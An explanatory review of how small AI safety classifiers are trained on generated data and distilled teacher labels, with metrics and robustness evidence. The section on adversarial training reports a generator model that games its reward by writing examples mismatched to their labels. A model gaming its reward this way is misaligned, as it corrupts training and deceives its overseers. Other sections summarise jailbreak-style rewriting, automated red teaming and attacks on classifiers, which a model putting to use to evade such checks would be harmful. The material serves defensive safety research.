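# Training small safety classifiers on synthetic data and distilled reasoning: methods and evidence on robustness

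## What a safety classifier does and how its robustness is measured

A safety classifier, also called a guard model or guardrail, labels text entering or leaving an AI system as harmful or harmless so that the system can block the harmful text. It runs alongside the large language model that answers the user. Many safety classifiers are small, and developers often train the small ones on synthetic data, which consists of examples written by another language model. Developers may also use distillation, in which a larger model (the teacher) supplies labels, scores or written explanations that the smaller model (the student) learns to reproduce.

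### Where the classifier sits

An input classifier checks the user's prompt before the main model starts work, so blocking a prompt also saves the computation needed to answer it. An output classifier checks the response, because an innocent-looking request sometimes produces a harmful answer, according to *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ran with the chip maker NVIDIA. However, the product may have to hold back text until the output check finishes. Some products use both classifiers, and a single model can score the prompt and response in one call.

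A safety classifier makes a system refuse more harmless requests, whether it filters prompts, responses or both. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's classifier Llama Guard 3 raised the false refusal rate by 95% when it filtered prompts, by 25% when it filtered responses, and by 102% when it filtered both. These increases are relative to Llama 3 with no filter, so the absolute increase depends on how often the unfiltered model refused harmless requests.

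Some responses look harmless without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced Anthropic's separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the response in the context of the prompt while the main model is still writing. Human attackers found serious failures in the exchange classifier about half as often per attempt as in the separate classifiers, but it used about 50% more compute.

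### What counts as harmful

Training a safety classifier requires first defining harm. A hazard taxonomy does this by listing the categories the classifier should catch, usually with guidelines on what is and isn't allowed within each one. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) uses six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. The industry consortium MLCommons publishes a list of 12 hazards called AILuminate. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) merges those 12 into seven, partly because public data had too few examples of some hazards to give each its own category.

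Safety taxonomies differ on what counts as harmful, and this affects classifiers' scores. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, adds a third label, "controversial", for content that some policies forbid and others allow. An operator can treat such content as harmful (strict mode) or harmless (loose mode). On ToxicChat, a test set of real prompts to a public chatbot, the smallest Qwen3Guard model has an F1 score (defined below, here on a scale of 0 to 100) of 65.1 in strict mode and 77.7 in loose mode. On the test set Aegis, it scores 90.8 in strict mode and 76.9 in loose mode. The report gives this model an average of 88.1 on English prompts, using the better mode for each test set. The average is 84.7 if strict mode is used throughout. The lower average is fairer because an operator has to pick a mode before knowing the right answers.

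### How a model gives its verdict

An encoder processes the whole text once and turns it into a list of numbers, *h*. A small final layer converts *h* into a score for each category *k*:

p_k = σ(w_k · h + b_k)

Here w_k and b_k are learned weights, and the sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The classifier blocks a text when a score reaches the threshold. The encoders of da Cruz Filho and colleagues output seven such scores, and a text counts as safe when all seven are below 0.5.

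A decoder writes its verdict as text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Llama Guard takes the category list and the conversation as input and writes "safe" or "unsafe". If the verdict is "unsafe", it also lists the codes of the violated categories. A decoder still yields a score, because it assigns a probability to each possible first token. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) computes this score as p(unsafe) / (p(safe) + p(unsafe)).

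The category list is part of a decoder's input, so an operator can change the policy without retraining. Inan and colleagues tried this on a test set that OpenAI had built around its own categories. Putting those categories and a few examples into the input raised Llama Guard's AUPRC (defined below) from 0.837 to 0.872.

A decoder needs another pass through the network for each token it writes. This adds little time for a three-token verdict but much more when the classifier writes out a reasoning trace first. *RealGuard* (2026) lists latencies of 29 milliseconds for Llama Guard 3 with 8 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model) and 792 milliseconds for a reasoning classifier of the same size.

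The smallest design is the linear probe, which has no language model of its own. It takes the activations ψ_t that the protected model has already computed at token *t* and applies one layer of weights: p_t = σ(W · ψ_t + b). Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. However, each probe works with only one model, because its weights fit only that model's activations.

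### Why developers want small ones

Encoders are larger than probes, with tens or hundreds of millions of parameters. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues trained encoders with 22 million and 66 million parameters, and Meta's Prompt Guard, which screens inputs for attempts to subvert the main model, has 86 million. Most decoders have between half a billion and 8 billion parameters, and a few are larger.

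A classifier checks every request, harmful or not, which is why Artificial Analysis calls it "a tax on every request". On an ordinary desktop processor, the 66-million-parameter encoder of da Cruz Filho and colleagues answered in about 24 milliseconds, and their half-billion-parameter decoder, stored in 8-bit numbers, took about 128 milliseconds. They say a guard with several billion parameters takes seconds on such hardware. Organisations that must keep data on their own machines and have no graphics processors need a classifier that runs on ordinary processors.

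Phones also limit how much memory a classifier can use. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak et al., 2024) describes a Llama Guard model shrunk to 440 megabytes, which produced its first token within 2.5 seconds on a Motorola phone. *MobileGrail* (late 2026) describes a guard for AI agents that operate a phone's apps. The guard runs on the neural processor of a Snapdragon 8 Elite chip, with its weights stored in 8 or 4 bits.

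Small classifiers also make it practical to run large ones, which then need to check only part of the traffic. In Anthropic's production design, a probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. Over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, that combination would have refused 0.05% of queries. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) similarly offers a model of 0.8 billion parameters for every request and one of 4 billion for deployments that can wait longer. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) places compact encoders in a middle tier, between narrow detectors and large decoders.

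### Llama Guard and its successors

Before 2023, developers who wanted to filter a chatbot mostly had to borrow tools built to moderate online comments, such as Google's Perspective API or OpenAI's moderation service. Inan and colleagues criticized these tools because they did not distinguish a user asking for something from an AI supplying it, each enforced one fixed policy, outsiders could not retrain them, and all used small, older kinds of models.

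In December 2023, Meta fine-tuned Llama 2, a general language model with 7 billion parameters, as a safety classifier (fine-tuning means training a model further on a narrow task). The team built a small dataset by taking prompts from a public Anthropic dataset, generating responses with a Llama model, and having in-house experts label 13,997 prompts and responses. They trained on three quarters of this data, making about one pass over it on a single machine. Meta released the weights, and a fine-tuned decoder that takes a taxonomy as input became the usual design.

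*TRACE* (2026), a benchmark whose makers tested 18 guard models, lists the details of those that followed. A selection:

| Guard model | Year | Parameters | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 2023 | 7B | 13,997 |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 2024 | 2B, 9B | 10,500 |
| WildGuard (Ai2) | 2024 | 7B | 86,759 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2024 | 1B, 8B | not listed |
| PolyGuard (Carnegie Mellon, Ai2) | 2025 | 0.5B, 8B | 1.91 million |
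| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 2025 | 0.6B, 4B, 8B | 1.19 million |
| YuFeng-XGuard (Alibaba) | 2026 | 0.6B, 8B | 2.80 million |

The smallest models shrank by a factor of about 14 while training sets grew two-hundredfold. Growth on that scale relies on automation. The Qwen team, for example, used language models to write prompts and label data, and translated examples into 15 more languages. Developers also kept building large guards. Llama Guard 4, from 2025, has 12 billion parameters, and on *TRACE* the larger version of a guard consistently detected unsafe content better than the smaller one.

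### The measures, and why rare harm distorts them

True positives (TP) are harmful items that the classifier flags, and false negatives (FN) are harmful items that it misses. False positives (FP) are harmless items that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are harmless items that it lets through. Most published scores are ratios calculated from these counts.

If a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, a classifier with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches 800 harmful requests and misses 200. It also wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless requests, so only about 7.4% of its 10,790 flags are correct. The last column below shows the same classifier on a balanced test set.

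| Measure | Formula | 1,000 harmful in 1,000,000 | 1,000 harmful, 1,000 harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 1% | 1% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 7.4% | 98.8% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.136 | 0.884 |

Recall and the false-positive rate stay put because each looks at harmful or harmless items alone. Precision mixes them, so it depends on π, the share of traffic that is harmful:

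precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

At the same recall, the false-positive rate in the example would have to fall to about 0.08% for half of the flags to be correct.

Published precision figures often come from test sets with a much higher share of harmful prompts than real traffic. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues report a precision of 0.994 for their half-billion-parameter student, measured on 5,761 harmful prompts and 600 harmless ones. At its recall of 70.8% and false-positive rate of 3.8%, fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct on the million requests above. Tuzhykov (2026, *SITO*) did a similar calculation for a commercial service that detects fraud and bullying, in a study commissioned by a software company. Precision on balanced English sets was at least 95.7% in every category, but if 1% of messages were harmful, the guaranteed precision of the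 social-engineering detector would be only 8.3%. Even for detectors with no false alarms in testing, guaranteed precision would be no more than about 20%, because roughly 115 harmless messages are too few to rule out a true false-positive rate as high as 3.2%.

F1 also describes only one threshold. Raising the threshold lowers both recall and the false-positive rate. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) covers all thresholds. It is computed by lowering the threshold step by step, recording precision P_n and recall R_n at each step, and summing (R_n − R_(n−1)) × P_n. A perfect classifier scores 1 and a random one scores the harmful share of the test set, so AUPRC also depends on π. Llama Guard reached 0.945 on its own test prompts and 0.626 on ToxicChat. Part of that drop is a real decline in performance, since ToxicChat follows a different policy and contains different prompts.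 Part of it comes from the harmful share, which is about 48% in Llama Guard's own prompts and about 7% in ToxicChat, so random guessing would score about 0.48 on the first and 0.07 on the second.

Recall at a fixed false-positive rate comes closer to what an operator needs to know. One chooses a tolerable rate α, tightens the threshold until the rate on harmless items is at most α, and reads off the recall that remains:

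recall at α = the highest recall among thresholds whose false-positive rate is ≤ α

Chegini and colleagues tested a fine-tuned classifier with 8 billion parameters that writes its reasoning before its verdict. At the default threshold, it caught 76.9% of harmful items and wrongly flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. When the threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless items, it caught 13.8% of harmful ones.

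Even this measure depends on which harmless items the tester picks. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds so that a classifier refuses 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers measure false-positive rates separately for several kinds of harmless text, including hard negatives (harmless examples that resemble harmful ones) and long documents from random traffic.

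### Four meanings of robustness

Researchers call a classifier robust when its performance survives some change, and they have at least four different changes in mind.

A classifier is robust to distribution shift if it stays accurate when the data it is used on differs from its training data. Researchers test this with examples from a new source. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public benchmarks but 33.8% of 145 newly written ones. The gap may be partly due to benchmark prompts in the model's training data.

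Robustness to an attacker who adapts requires separate tests, because the attacker sees what the classifier blocks and tries something else. Testers count successes per thousand attempts or measure the hours until the first success. They worry most about a universal jailbreak, a single way of prompting that gets harmful answers to most questions in a domain.

Robustness to wrong training labels matters because people and teacher models both mislabel examples. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) defines it as the rate at which a classifier's F1 falls as the share of corrupted labels rises. Na's 395-million-parameter encoder had an F1 of 83.04 with the original labels and 80.56 with 30% of them corrupted, a loss of about 0.8 points for every 10% of labels corrupted.

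A classifier is robust to compression if its verdicts are as good after pruning (removing parts of the network) or quantisation (storing its numbers in fewer bits) as they were before. Researchers test this by comparing its scores before and after compression.

A good result on one of these is weak evidence of a good result on the others. Accuracy on new test data is an average, while an attacker looks for the worst case. Even if a classifier catches 99% of harmful prompts from a new source, an attacker who finds a phrasing it misses can reuse it. Likewise, resistance to attack does not show that a classifier works on other kinds of content. The Anthropic classifiers that held up against months of human attack were trained on data about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so their resistance is no evidence that they would recognise bullying.

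Na's label experiment corrupted labels at random. Random errors partly cancel out over a large training set, but a teacher model's systematic errors do not. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues found that their teacher, Llama Guard 3, systematically failed to flag personal information, and they had to correct 1,711 labels so that the students would not learn the same error. Na's encoder had a recall of only 44.8% at a false-positive rate of 1% even with uncorrupted labels, although its performance declined gradually as more labels were corrupted.

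Compression tests measure how closely a compressed model matches the original, so a model can pass them while keeping all the original's weaknesses. A good result in one language also may not hold in another. After Fedorov and colleagues pruned, quantised and retrained their 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard, its false-positive rate fell from 9.0% to 8.4% in English but rose from 1.2% to 7.2% in French.

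## Generating training examples from a written policy

Training a classifier for a new policy requires examples of text that breaks the policy and of text that only seems to. Real datasets rarely contain enough of either. Mazza and Levi (2026) found in *BARRED* that only two of the 278 rules in the test set of DynaGuard, a public benchmark of dialogues labelled against custom rules, had at least 20 labelled dialogues and at least one violation.

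Collected examples can also be too alike. Mazza and Levi took 112 research plans from another benchmark. The plans were supposed to break their instructions, and all 112 did so by leaving out a closing marker. A classifier trained on them could learn to check only for that marker.

Privacy also limits the use of real prompts, because they come from people's conversations. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, cites privacy as one reason for using generated data. Few users ask about the most dangerous subjects, and a good collection of questions and correct answers on them would itself be a hazard.

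Generated data avoids these problems. The developer writes down the policy, has a language model produce examples that comply with it and examples that violate it, and generates new ones when the policy changes.

### From rules to labelled text

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the predecessors of the exchange classifier discussed above. Anthropic trained these original classifiers on data generated from a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden content categories. The chemical-weapons constitution forbids help with acquiring, producing, formulating or delivering the most tightly controlled chemical agents, and with evading controls on their supply.

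The permitted list is far longer than the forbidden one. It includes ordinary chemistry, such as the chemistry of baking, and everyday requests, such as a workout plan. It also includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID. "Permitted" here means only that this classifier should leave the request to the main model's own safety training. Some permitted entries, such as purifying natural gas and scaling up agricultural production, reuse words from the forbidden list, so the classifier can't rely on words like "purify" alone. Classifiers trained without the data generated from the permitted list caught far fewer attacks.

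Next, a helpful-only model, which has not been trained to refuse requests, writes queries that span all the categories. For each query, it writes both a harmful and a harmless answer. The model still sometimes refuses, so another model filters out these refusals. A refusal labeled as a harmful answer would teach the classifier to block refusals. Sharma and colleagues call this filtering crucial, and they also remove off-topic answers.

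The pipeline then applies transformations that change an example's wording but keep its meaning and therefore its label. It uses translation, paraphrase, changes to the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the main model) and rewriting in the style of known jailbreaks, alone or in combination. In tests at a fixed false-positive rate, classifiers generally caught more attacks when they were trained with more kinds of transformation or on more data.

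Training examples can also come from automated red teaming, in which a model writes new attacks from descriptions of known ones, first outlining a conversation and then filling in each stage. At first, Sharma and colleagues kept every attack that drew a harmful answer, and the resulting classifiers refused too many harmless prompts. Many of those answers had drifted away from the forbidden question. The team therefore also required each answer to overlap enough with a helpful-only model's answer to the plain question. They balanced the attacks with about as many harmless questions on the same subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. The attacks and harmless questions together made up less than 2% of the training examples.

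This source of training examples improved the prototype that Anthropic opened to human attackers. Sharma and colleagues left it out of the later chemical-weapons classifiers because the supposedly harmless questions were too close to the forbidden categories and added noise.

Finally, the training set takes in pools of harmless text. Anthropic collected them from outside contractors and did not use its customers' conversations.

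The team fine-tuned Claude models on the result. The best classifiers came from a checkpoint that had only been pretrained to predict text. Models that had already been through safety training did worse, probably because they had learned other notions of harm. Such a model might treat any talk of explosives as harmful, although the constitution covers only chemical weapons.

The output classifier has to judge an answer while the main model is still writing it, so each training example teaches it at every token. For an answer with label y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), the training loss is

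loss = λ · L_text + Σ_t BCE(y, p_t)

L_text is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, and λ sets its weight. BCE is binary cross-entropy, which is large when the probability p_t at token t is far from the label. That probability mixes the current score z_t with the highest score so far:

p_t = (1 − ω) · σ(z_t) + ω · max_{s ≤ t} σ(z_s)

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. By the end, one high score anywhere in an answer counts against the whole answer. This matches deployment, where the classifier stops the answer at the first score above the threshold.

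### One invented rule, step by step

Suppose a bookshop runs a chat assistant with the rule "do not reveal how a novel ends". In an invented novel, *The Glass Orchard*, a gardener turns out to have stolen a necklace. The pipeline might produce the following examples.

| Step | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Query from a forbidden category | Who took the necklace in *The Glass Orchard*? | Forbidden |
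| Harmful answer | The gardener, who confesses in the last chapter. | Forbidden |
| Harmless answer to the same query | It vanishes at a summer party, and the police suspect three guests. | Permitted |
| Accidental refusal | Sorry, I can't help with that. | Removed |
| Query from a permitted category | What is *The Glass Orchard* about? | Permitted |
| Translation | Qui a volé le collier dans *The Glass Orchard* ? | Forbidden |
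| Paraphrase | the necklace thing in glass orchard, who did it | Forbidden |
| Attack-style query | Write a quiz on every chapter, with an answer key. | Forbidden |
| Contractors' pool | Do you sell birthday cards? | Permitted |

Each transformed row keeps the label of the original, which is reliable only if the transformation preserves the meaning. For example, if a paraphrase changed "who took the necklace" to "who is suspected of taking the necklace", the query would become permitted but keep the label "forbidden".

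The rule also doesn't specify whether a twist halfway through the book counts as an ending, or whether the assistant may discuss the ending with someone who has finished the book. Unless the bookshop adds these cases to one of its lists, the answers will depend on how the generating model happens to write its examples.

### Many generators and paired lookalikes

A single model tends to generate repetitive examples. *SingGuard-NSFA* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026), a project of the Chinese company Ant Group, instead used 74 open-weight models to generate them. Its policy covers AI agents, which act through tools such as file systems and web services. The policy defines 185 kinds of risk, 160 in user requests and 25 in agent responses, ranging from theft of confidential data to requests that waste computing power.

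Each generator receives every definition, which makes up to 11,840 prompts on the user side alone. The generator writes pairs of a risky example and a matching hard negative. For instance, a risky answer sets up a scheduled task that installs a backdoor, and the matching hard negative schedules a nightly backup.

Another model, Qwen3.5-122B, then labels every example independently, and the pipeline discards any example where its label differs from the generator's. The pipeline also removes near-duplicates within the risky examples and within the harmless ones, but it keeps nearly identical pairs of one risky and one harmless example because they are the most instructive.

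In a second round, the generators receive one earlier risky example at a time and write variations on it. The pipeline keeps about 1,000 of these per kind of risk, balanced across generators. It then translates the English text into 132 languages, checks the labels again, and has a larger 397-billion-parameter Qwen model relabel everything. About 935,000 user queries and 274,000 agent responses remain.

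Li and colleagues fine-tuned four Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters on this data. Each model can either write an analysis before its verdict, which takes 3.6 to 7.2 seconds, or give scores through small added layers in about 50 milliseconds. The table shows the largest model's results when it writes an analysis, with F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published precision and recall.

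| Test set | Harmful | Harmless | F1 | False-positive rate | F1 if everything is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own benchmark, queries | 29,474 | 33,957 | 96.95 | 4% | 63.5 |
| Own benchmark, responses | 14,314 | 15,658 | 98.31 | 3% | 64.6 |
| Queries from five public datasets | 2,315 | 1,120 | 91.29 | 33% | 80.5 |

On the public datasets, the SingGuard model wrongly flags a third of the harmless queries. Its F1 of 91.29 does not show this because two thirds of that test set is harmful, so blocking everything would score 80.5. Seven of the ten other guards wrongly flag even more, including Llama Guard 3 at about 51% and AgentDoG 1.5, which had the best F1 among them, at about 73%. The remaining three flag fewer harmless queries but catch only 11% to 66% of the harmful ones, compared with 98% for the SingGuard model. Everyday traffic would probably trigger fewer false alarms, because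 the harmless items in this set come from collections about attacks on agents, and many presumably look suspicious. But even the 4% false-alarm rate on the team's own benchmark is high for routine use. At that rate, if 1% of queries were harmful, only about one flag in five would be correct.

Li and colleagues also used this data to train small layers added to Llama Guard 3, leaving its original weights unchanged. Its recall on their query benchmark rose from 52.5% to 94.1%, and its F1 from 67.7 to 85.2. The published figures imply that its false-positive rate also rose, from about 2% to about 23%, so part of the gain came from flagging more queries overall.

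When Li and colleagues added the second round of generated queries to the first, the query data nearly doubled and F1 on their own queries rose by 0.2 to 0.4 points, depending on model size. On the public datasets, the 9-billion-parameter model trained on the second round alone did about as well as the one trained on both (91.37 against 91.29). Li and colleagues did not test fewer generators or leave out the hard negatives, so the results don't show how much either choice contributed.

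### A debate over every label

BARRED, which Mazza and Levi developed at the company Plurai, builds a classifier for a single custom rule. It needs only a description of the rule and 10 to 30 unlabelled examples, and it produces 1,000 training examples per rule. SingGuard-NSFA, by comparison, uses over a million in total.

To keep the examples varied, a model first lists dimensions, the ways cases under the rule can differ. It then lists values for each dimension with their probabilities, which draws out unusual values that it would rarely produce if asked for one example at a time. For the bookshop rule, one dimension might be how an answer gives the ending away, with values such as "outright" and "by implication". The pipeline picks a dimension, a value and a label at random, and the model writes a borderline case that fits all three.

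The written case may not match its intended label. Suppose that the pipeline asks for a permitted answer touching on implication, and the model writes "Readers who like Inspector Marsh will be glad that she returns in the sequel." That answer reveals that Marsh survives. To catch such errors, BARRED has models debate each label. An advocate always argues for the intended label. Two judges give their verdicts separately, one with instructions to be lenient and one with instructions to be strict, and they can revise them after reading the other arguments. With k judges, the pipeline accepts a case when

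Σ_i χ_i = k

where χ_i is 1 if judge i agrees with the intended label and 0 otherwise. In other words, both judges must agree with the label within two rounds. If they don't, the generator rewrites the case in light of their objections, and the pipeline drops the case if it keeps failing.

In one real example, the rule was that an assistant must never give out employees' GPS coordinates. The generator was supposed to write a dialogue that followed the rule, but the assistant in its draft listed the coordinates of three named technicians. Both judges rejected the label. In the rewritten dialogue, the assistant declined to share the coordinates and gave the locations of two service centres instead.

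Mazza and Levi tested the classifiers on four rules: replying in a set way to a user who repeats a message three times, the GPS rule, checking whether a research plan follows its instructions, and detecting health advice. The table gives accuracy on test cases that people wrote or labelled.

| Model | Repetition | GPS privacy | Plans | Health advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, trained with BARRED | 92% | 80% | 87% | 79% |
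| Qwen2.5 14B, trained with BARRED | 93% | 85% | 92% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, untrained | 48% | 53% | 50% | 60% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 89% | 77% | 87% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 82% | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-5-mini | 94% | 87% | 92% | 73% |

The training clearly works, since the untrained 14-billion-parameter model is barely better than guessing. The 3-billion-parameter classifier matches or beats gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI guard that accepts custom policies and is nearly seven times its size. But GPT-5-mini, which generated and judged all the training data, beats the small classifier on three of the four rules, so Mazza and Levi go too far in claiming that it matches or beats the much larger general models. Each test set has only 112 to 200 cases, so every score is uncertain by about five points either way, and many of the gaps are within that range.

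On the GPS and health-advice rules, every model that Mazza and Levi compared scores higher on synthetic test cases than on human ones, even though a person checked every synthetic case. The 3-billion-parameter model gets 95% on the synthetic health-advice cases and 79% on the human ones. GPT-4.1, which had no BARRED training, drops from 97% to 85%. This suggests that the synthetic cases for these two rules are easier, and that a developer who tests only on synthetic data may overestimate the classifier. The other two rules don't show this pattern. On the plans rule, GPT-4.1 gets 58% on the synthetic cases and 80% on the human ones, and on the repetition rule, both Qwen models trained with BARRED do slightly worse on the synthetic cases.

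Mazza and Levi also trained on data generated without the debate, and accuracy on the human test set fell from 85% to 58%. When a single model criticised and revised its own examples instead, accuracy was 53%. They think a model working alone tends to confirm its first judgement.

### Training the generator against the classifier

Ilin and colleagues had the generator learn from the classifier's mistakes. They started with examples from human red teamers and public datasets. Language models then expanded the list of harmful concepts, put each concept in a realistic query, and varied the style. This produced a million queries, half of them safe. The classifier is a language model with 300 million parameters.

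They then selected examples that were difficult for the classifier but still learnable. They dropped the 20% with the highest loss, which were likely to be errors or outliers, and kept the remaining examples with above-average loss. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter generator on these examples, used it to generate 10,000 new ones, and trained the classifier further on them.

In the adversarial stage, the generator learned by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a high reward. The reward was the classifier's loss on the generated example, measured against the rest of its batch:

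R_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the loss on example i. An example that fools the classifier earns a high reward. The results on ToxicChat show what each stage did:

| Training | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned public datasets | 0.686 | 0.737 |
| Plus examples from the fine-tuned generator | 0.572 | 0.783 |
| Plus one round of reinforcement learning | 0.566 | 0.776 |
| Plus a second round | 0.470 | 0.694 |

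Fine-tuning the generator raised the classifier's AUPRC, meaning it ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones more reliably. F1 fell, which suggests that the scores shifted and the default threshold no longer suited them. An operator could fix this by choosing a new threshold. Reinforcement learning lowered both AUPRC and F1.

The reward caused the failure because it rose whenever the classifier's verdict disagreed with the recorded label. The generator could most easily cause a disagreement by writing an example that didn't fit its label. When asked for a safe prompt, it wrote an unsafe one. The classifier correctly called it unsafe, but the label was "safe", so the classifier's loss was high and the generator was rewarded. The classifier then trained on the wrong label. With less constrained forms of reinforcement learning, the generator soon collapsed into repetitive nonsense. Checking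 the examples before training, with a debate like BARRED's, might have removed the mislabelled ones, but Ilin and colleagues did not report trying this in their loop.

### What limits coverage

A classifier trained on examples generated from a written policy learns little about harms the policy leaves out. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, the classifiers of Ilin and colleagues reached an F1 of about 0.66 at best, while HarmAug, which trains a small guard on a larger guard's verdicts, scored 0.81. Ilin and colleagues suspect that the dataset includes unsafe categories that their training data covered poorly. The risk list behind SingGuard-NSFA deliberately covers only 8 of the 17 threats to agents listed by the security organisation OWASP, partly because its models process one message at a time and can't detect an attack that unfolds over several.

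Within each category, the examples reflect the generator's habits, and using many generators helps less if they are related. Li and colleagues generated examples with 74 models, 30 of them from the Qwen family. Both models that checked the labels, the four models they trained, and three of the seven judges that labelled the benchmarks are also Qwen models. Two of those three judges had checked the training data. A blind spot shared by Qwen models could therefore affect every stage without showing up in the scores. Li and colleagues warn that their results may be inflated because they built the risk list, the training data and two of the three benchmarks. Their non-English text is nearly all machine translation, which may differ from how native speakers write such requests.

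Comparing generated text with real text can correct some of these habits. Ilin and colleagues represented each example's meaning as a list of numbers, and kept a generated example only if its similarity to some real example was at least 0.60 on a scale where 1 is identical. On ToxicChat, this raised F1 from 0.55 to 0.77 and AUPRC from 0.56 to 0.79. The real examples also came from ToxicChat, so the filter selected text resembling the test. It would also discard unusual examples, including some that might resemble a new kind of attack. Cunningham and colleagues list training data closer to production traffic among the ways Anthropic's newer classifiers could improve.

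More data of the same kind helps little. When Ilin and colleagues increased their generated data from 100,000 to a million examples, F1 fell from 0.589 to 0.554 on ToxicChat and rose by 0.02 to 0.08 on the other three test sets. Removing duplicates doesn't solve this, because the usual methods detect similar wording and miss examples that express the same idea in different words. When Li and colleagues merged their two rounds of query data, 936,018 examples in all, near-duplicate removal cut only 613. The second round raised F1 only slightly, which suggests that much of its data repeated what the models had already learned.

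Wrong labels may do more damage here than in tests with random errors. Na's encoder, described above, lost only about 2.5 points of F1 when 30% of its labels were wrong, whereas Mazza and Levi's classifier lost 27 points of accuracy without the debate. The two tests differ in many ways, but a generator writing borderline cases probably makes most of its errors near the boundary, where they shift the line the classifier learns. With only 1,000 examples, little else in the data corrects them.

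Ilin and colleagues use the training loss to look for mislabeled examples. They add a term that rewards a wider spread of losses across examples, so that the losses separate into three clusters: safe examples, unsafe examples and anomalies. Removing the anomalies raised F1 on all four test sets, from 0.49 to 0.59 on ToxicChat. AUPRC fell slightly on two of the sets, including ToxicChat.

Checking labels can also make the training examples easier. In one BARRED example for the repetition rule, a customer asks whether adding legs to a bet raises the payout, then whether it lowers the payout, then whether removing legs lowers it. The pipeline requested this example to teach that questions with opposite meanings are not repeats, but one judge counted them as the same message. In the accepted version, the customer asks only two of those questions and then something unrelated. The label is now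 correct whether or not those two questions count as repeats, so the example no longer teaches the distinction.

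## Learning from a larger classifier's verdicts

BARRED needs several model calls to label one example. A developer who already has a strong safety classifier can instead use the simplest form of distillation, which is to label the examples with that classifier and train a small one to give the same verdicts.

### The distillation loss

A teacher can hand over its judgement as a hard label, which is only the verdict, or as a soft label, which is its probability that the text is harmful. The usual training loss combines the teacher's probability p with a label c that comes with the example (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless):

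loss = (1 − λ) · KL(p ‖ q) + λ · BCE(c, q)

Here q is the student's probability of harm, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the label counts. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the student's probability is from the teacher's, and is zero when they match. BCE is the binary cross-entropy introduced above.

KL(p ‖ q) = p · ln(p / q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

BCE(c, q) = −[c · ln q + (1 − c) · ln(1 − q)]

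Suppose the teacher gives a prompt 0.9, the student gives it 0.6, the label is 1 and λ is 0.5. Then

- KL = 0.9 · ln(0.9 / 0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1 / 0.4) ≈ 0.226
- BCE = −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.511
- loss = 0.5 · 0.226 + 0.5 · 0.511 ≈ 0.369

Minimising this loss pulls the student towards a blend of the two signals, (1 − λ)p + λc, which is 0.95 here. If the label had been 0, the blend would be 0.45, and training would push the student down from 0.6. The student therefore learns to be unsure when the teacher and the label disagree.

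Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) train with this loss in *HarmAug*, although the cross-entropy in their paper lacks its minus sign. As printed, it would reward confident mistakes.

### HarmAug

Lee and colleagues started with WildGuardMix, the public data behind the guard WildGuard. They argued that a small student trained on it lags behind large guards because its harmful prompts are too alike, so they added generated ones:

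1. Gemma, a language model with 2 billion parameters, read a few examples from the dataset and wrote new harmful instructions, 100,000 in all.
2. One model wrote a refusal to each instruction and another wrote a harmful answer. A third copy of the instruction had no answer at all.
3. Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters, scored every copy. A score above 0.5 became the label "harmful".
4. A 435-million-parameter encoder, DeBERTa, trained on the old and new examples together.

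The teacher's labels catch cases where the generator misses its target. One instruction asked for a story about the moral implications of lifelike fake avatars and stressed the need for regulation. Llama Guard 3 scored it 0.002, so it entered the training set as a harmless example.

The table gives averages over four public test sets. The ± figures are standard deviations over three training runs.

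| Model | Parameters | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, WildGuardMix only | 435M | 0.727 ± 0.006 | 0.796 ± 0.006 |
| Student, plus copies with random word edits | 435M | 0.713 ± 0.012 | 0.816 ± 0.000 |
| Student, plus HarmAug data | 435M | 0.736 ± 0.008 | 0.836 ± 0.006 |
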